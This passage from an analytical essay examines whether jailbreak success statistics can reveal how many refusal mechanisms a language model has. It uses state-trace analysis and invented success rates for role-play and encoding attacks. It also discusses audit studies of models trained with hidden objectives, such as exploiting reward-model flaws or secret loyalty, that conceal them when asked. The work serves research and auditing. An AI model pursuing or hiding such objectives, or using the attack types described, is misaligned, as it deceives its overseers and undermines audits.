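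Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones at every level of damage. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer produced only one kind of deficit. The same kind of damage in the same place can therefore produce opposite patterns, purely because of which connections are removed.

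This makes a double dissociation between two individual cases much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes similar patterns in another single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages enough copies of a network, a few will be unusually bad at one task and a few at the other. Jailbreak testers face the same risk, since a benchmark with 30 attacks has 435 pairs of attacks. If chance alone produced opposite patterns on two subjects for 1% of those pairs, a tester who checked them all would expect to find about four.

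Chater argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to uncover cognitive structure, but notes that even a single dissociation can challenge some types of model. The value of a dissociation as evidence depends on the candidate explanations and what each predicts.

### A test with fewer assumptions

Dunn and Kirsner proposed replacing the search for a task that damage spares with a method called reversed association. A researcher measures performance on two tasks under several conditions and checks whether one always rises when the other does. The method is part of state-trace analysis, which plots the two measures against each other. If a single hidden variable drives both measures, and both rise with it, the points must lie on one rising curve.

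The reasoning carries over to jailbreaks, although these psychologists were not writing about them. Suppose a single variable $\theta$ describes how weak a model's refusal signal is, and the success rates of attacks A and B are $r_A = g_A(\theta)$ and $r_B = g_B(\theta)$, where both functions increase. The tester doesn't need to know either function. Because $g_A$ increases, each value of $r_A$ corresponds to one value of $\theta$, which gives

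$$r_B = g_B\big(g_A^{-1}(r_A)\big)$$

The right-hand side increases with $r_A$, so the two attacks must rank all conditions in the same order. The conditions could be different subjects, system prompts or versions of a model. Here are some invented rates for three versions:

| Version | Role-play attack | Encoding attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

From version 1 to version 2, the role-play rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, while the encoding rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If these are the true rates, no single variable $\theta$ that raises both can explain the changes, because the increase in the role-play rate would require a higher $\theta$, which would also raise the encoding rate.

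The fall in the encoding rate is fairly small and could be noise. If the true rates were equal, a fall that large would occur roughly one time in 20 with 100 independent requests per version, and about one time in 2,000 with 400. A tester who compares many attacks and picks out the clearest reversal needs even stronger evidence.

The test also assumes that both rates rise with the hidden variable. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) gives an example from psychology in which this assumption fails. In a standard model of how people sort objects into categories, a single number describes how much attention goes to one feature. As that number rises, performance keeps improving on one task but improves and then declines on the other. The points lie on a curve that bends, although only one variable has changed.

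A jailbreak's success rate could easily rise and then fall as models become more capable. An encoding attack may first succeed more often because the model can decode the request, and then less often because it detects the harm in the decoded text. With enough conditions, a tester might see that the points still lie along one curve, but three points are too few to show this because some curve will fit any three.

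If the attacks rank every condition alike, one variable is enough to explain the results, but Ashby and Bamber point out that two or more variables can also produce a single rising curve. For example, if training strengthens several gates together across a family of models, every attack might become less effective at about the same rate.

### When the second variable is capability

Even a convincing reversal does not show that a model has a second refusal mechanism, because an attack's success depends on whether the model understands the request as well as on whether it refuses. If there are no filters, all three versions understand the role-play prompts, and every answer is useful, the rates above could come from versions with one shared refusal mechanism but different abilities to read the code.

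| Version | Role-play: fails to refuse | Encoding: understands | Encoding: fails to refuse, if it understands | Encoding: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The gate weakens with each version, which helps both attacks. The encoding attack has its lowest success rate on version 2 only because that version is bad at reading the code. State-trace analysis correctly finds that two things vary, but the second is the model's ability to read the code, not another gate.

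A tester with black-box access could discover this by running a control test with harmless requests in the same code. Dividing each version's encoding rate by the share of requests it understood gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which puts the versions in the same order as their role-play rates. If the order had still been reversed after this correction, that would have been better evidence that two variables affect refusal itself.

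Those two variables could still belong to a single mechanism. For example, safety training could change both the strength of a gate's signal and the gate's threshold. Ashby and Bamber stress that the method counts the quantities that vary and doesn't show how many systems underlie them. Dunn, who helped develop the method, agrees that it can't distinguish several parameters of one system from the parameters of several systems.

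Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, studied a network whose internals they knew because they had built it. They trained some copies at a slow learning rate and others at a fast one to predict two kinds of sequence, then plotted performance on one kind against performance on the other as training progressed. The fast and slow copies fell on two separate curves, which many psychologists would have taken as evidence of two processes. The researchers had expected a single curve, since the copies differed only in how fast they learned. A simpler network with one layer of connections did produce a single curve.

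The experiment suggests that comparing versions of a model by their attack statistics can mislead. Two training runs could build the same kind of safety circuit at different speeds and leave different patterns of vulnerability. An outsider who plotted the success rates of two attacks across both runs might wrongly infer that one run had created an additional safeguard.

### What more access adds

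Different internal mechanisms can produce the same black-box statistics, so auditors have a reason to ask for more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and test how it changes under further training. They also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For questions about refusal, these records could be as useful as activations. For example, a tester who knew that the developer had put a filter in front of the model would not need to infer this from which prompts were blocked.

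*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* emphasises the strengths of black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results come from the system itself and faithfully reflect how it behaves in practice. Activation measurements lack this advantage, because researchers have to work out what they imply for the model's replies. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor may want to know both what a system does and how it does it.

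Experiments have begun to measure how much access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models' replies during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

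This result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered, because the fourth team had neither. Searching the data might have been enough without the weights. Only one team was in that position, so its failure could also have been due to its methods or bad luck.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives a different impression. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, that the models do not admit to when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write diverse prompts for the target, and they require only the ability to send prompts and read the replies.

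The training method also had a large effect on audit success. Audits succeeded more often when Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the model with synthetic documents than with demonstrations. Better training against confession made audits harder. A tool's success on one set of models may therefore poorly predict its success on another, even with the same access.

In both experiments, the auditors had to discover what a model was inclined to do, not explain the mechanism behind it. Well-chosen prompts can reveal an inclination because it eventually appears in the model's replies. But the replies may never reveal whether refusal depends on one gate or several, as the pair of models with fraud and weapons signals showed. The success of prompting tools in *AuditBench* is encouraging for finding hidden behaviour, including jailbreaks that nobody has tried, but it does little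 to weaken Moore and Anderson's arguments.

### Explanations from the inside are not unique either

Even with white-box access, researchers can find more than one valid explanation of a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and check it against standard interpretability criteria. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm passed causal tests, in which researchers change the activations and check that the network responds as the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the activation space.

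If researchers can't find a unique explanation for a tiny network they can inspect completely, they are unlikely to find one for a language model. The circuit that Mehrbod and colleagues found for compliance in Llama-2 may be one of many that would have passed the same tests. Steering experiments have a similar weakness, since even steering in a random direction sometimes turns refusals into answers.

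But someone with white-box access can still rule out many explanations that an outsider can't. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted all had to reproduce the behaviour, and some also had to pass intervention tests, while an explanation based on attack statistics only has to fit the statistics. An intervention would have distinguished the one-gate model from the two-gate model, which no prompt could do.

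A developer may also be able to answer a practical question when the full explanation can't be determined. To repair a weakness, the developer might need to know only whether a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues could answer that for several kinds of jailbreak without identifying the circuit that computes harmfulness. The repair would be the same for any two circuits that match on this point. Méloux and colleagues mention a proposal to require explanations to satisfy several complementary criteria, which should at least reduce the number of possible explanations.

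### The models researchers open and the models people use

Researchers have measured refusal directions and safety circuits mostly in open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 and 2024. Testers are usually more interested in closed models that are much larger and newer, reason before they answer, and may have filters around them. Testers who use the white-box results as a guide to these closed models have to assume that refusal works similarly in both groups.

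Some findings hold across models. Like Llama-2, Claude Sonnet 4 is vulnerable to harmful openings, and the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also depended on how the reply began. Both are encouraging, but the first concerns only behaviour, and the second comes from a single prompt in a model no longer among the strongest.

Other results suggest that refusal mechanisms differ between models. The effect of removing a refusal direction varied widely across reasoning models, and Wollschläger and colleagues found more refusal dimensions in larger Qwen models. A mechanism that looks simple in a small model may therefore be more complex in a large one.

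The most promising way to connect the two groups would be to calibrate the statistics. Researchers could run the same attacks on many open-weight models, measure the refusal mechanisms inside each, and check how often each pattern of attack success occurs with each mechanism. If 18 of 20 models with a given pattern had a shared gate, the pattern would be useful evidence that a 21st model with it also had one. Moore's and Anderson's arguments don't rule this out, because they concern every possible machine, and training may produce only a small range of designs.

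The calibration would be reliable only if the closed model came from the same range, and a common developer does not ensure that. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, formal structures often worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but hardly ever against the company's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Anyone who studied refusal inside GPT-OSS-120B to learn about GPT-5.1 would be studying a model that resists the attacks they wanted to explain. OpenAI has the weights of both models, so it could run the same measurements on each.
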